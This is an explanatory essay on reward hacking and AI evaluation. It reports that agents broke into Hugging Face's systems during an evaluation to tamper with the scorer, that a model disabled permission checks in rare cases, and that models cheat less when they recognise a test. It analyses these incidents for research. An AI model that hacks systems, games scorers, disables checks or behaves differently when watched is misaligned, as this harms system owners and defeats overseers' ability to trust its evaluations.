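In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The investigation covered about a week of activity and left out questions such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

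This incident could be an example of any of the three ideas that earlier sections tried to formalise. It looks like reward hacking because the agents tried to influence a score. It could illustrate instrumental convergence because they sought access to systems as a means to something else. It could involve mesa-optimisation if training had given the agents a lasting objective of scoring well. Or they may have been pursuing the task in their prompt with too little regard for its limits.

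These explanations need different tests. To test for instrumental convergence, researchers would have to check whether agents with very different goals seek the same access. To test for a lasting objective, they would have to remove the score from the task and check whether the agents still look for one. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" drove such incidents and how training produced them. Investigators will need to define "motive" first, or they may only collect the reasons that models write down, which may not match the process that produced the behaviour.

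An incident also does not show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 getting round safeguards or disabling permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal. This rate is far below those in the tests of cheating, but it does not contradict them. If only one completion in 10,000 offered a shortcut, a model that took every shortcut would have a rate of 0.01 per cent. We cannot compare the figures without knowing how many opportunities each model had.

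The absence of misbehaviour is even harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means neither a high nor a low rate of misbehaviour would be clear evidence against the worry.

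When peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers an obvious way to cheat, it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. After peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from only one environment. Still, they suggest that a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere.

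A formal encoding would have to specify in advance what counts as absence. Researchers could predict, for instance, that a model that hides misbehaviour will cheat at least ten percentage points more often when nothing suggests a test. A smaller difference would count against the claim. They could also plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records that monitors check. If the monitors found nearly all the planted cases and few others, the low rate would be better evidence of good behaviour, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers planted.

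### What the small models left out

The statistical models and the gold-model experiments left out adversarial Goodhart, in which someone deliberately manipulates the proxy. Frontier agents now come much closer to doing this, because they write about how a scorer works and act on what they find.

Most of the formal models also assume that measuring a system leaves its behaviour unchanged. A gridworld agent follows the same policy whether or not anyone is evaluating it, so researchers can measure its true reward at each level of pressure. But if a model cheats less when told it is in a benchmark, the gap between its score and its ordinary behaviour depends on the test itself. Estimates of that gap from tests the model can recognise could then be wrong even with a very large sample.

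The models of reward hacking described earlier also do not account for the effect of inoculation prompting. They represent training only by a reward function and the policies available to the agent. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a short statement that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the rewards were the same and the rate of hacking was almost the same. To predict this, a formal model would need to represent which other behaviours the language model has learned to associate with hacking from its training text.
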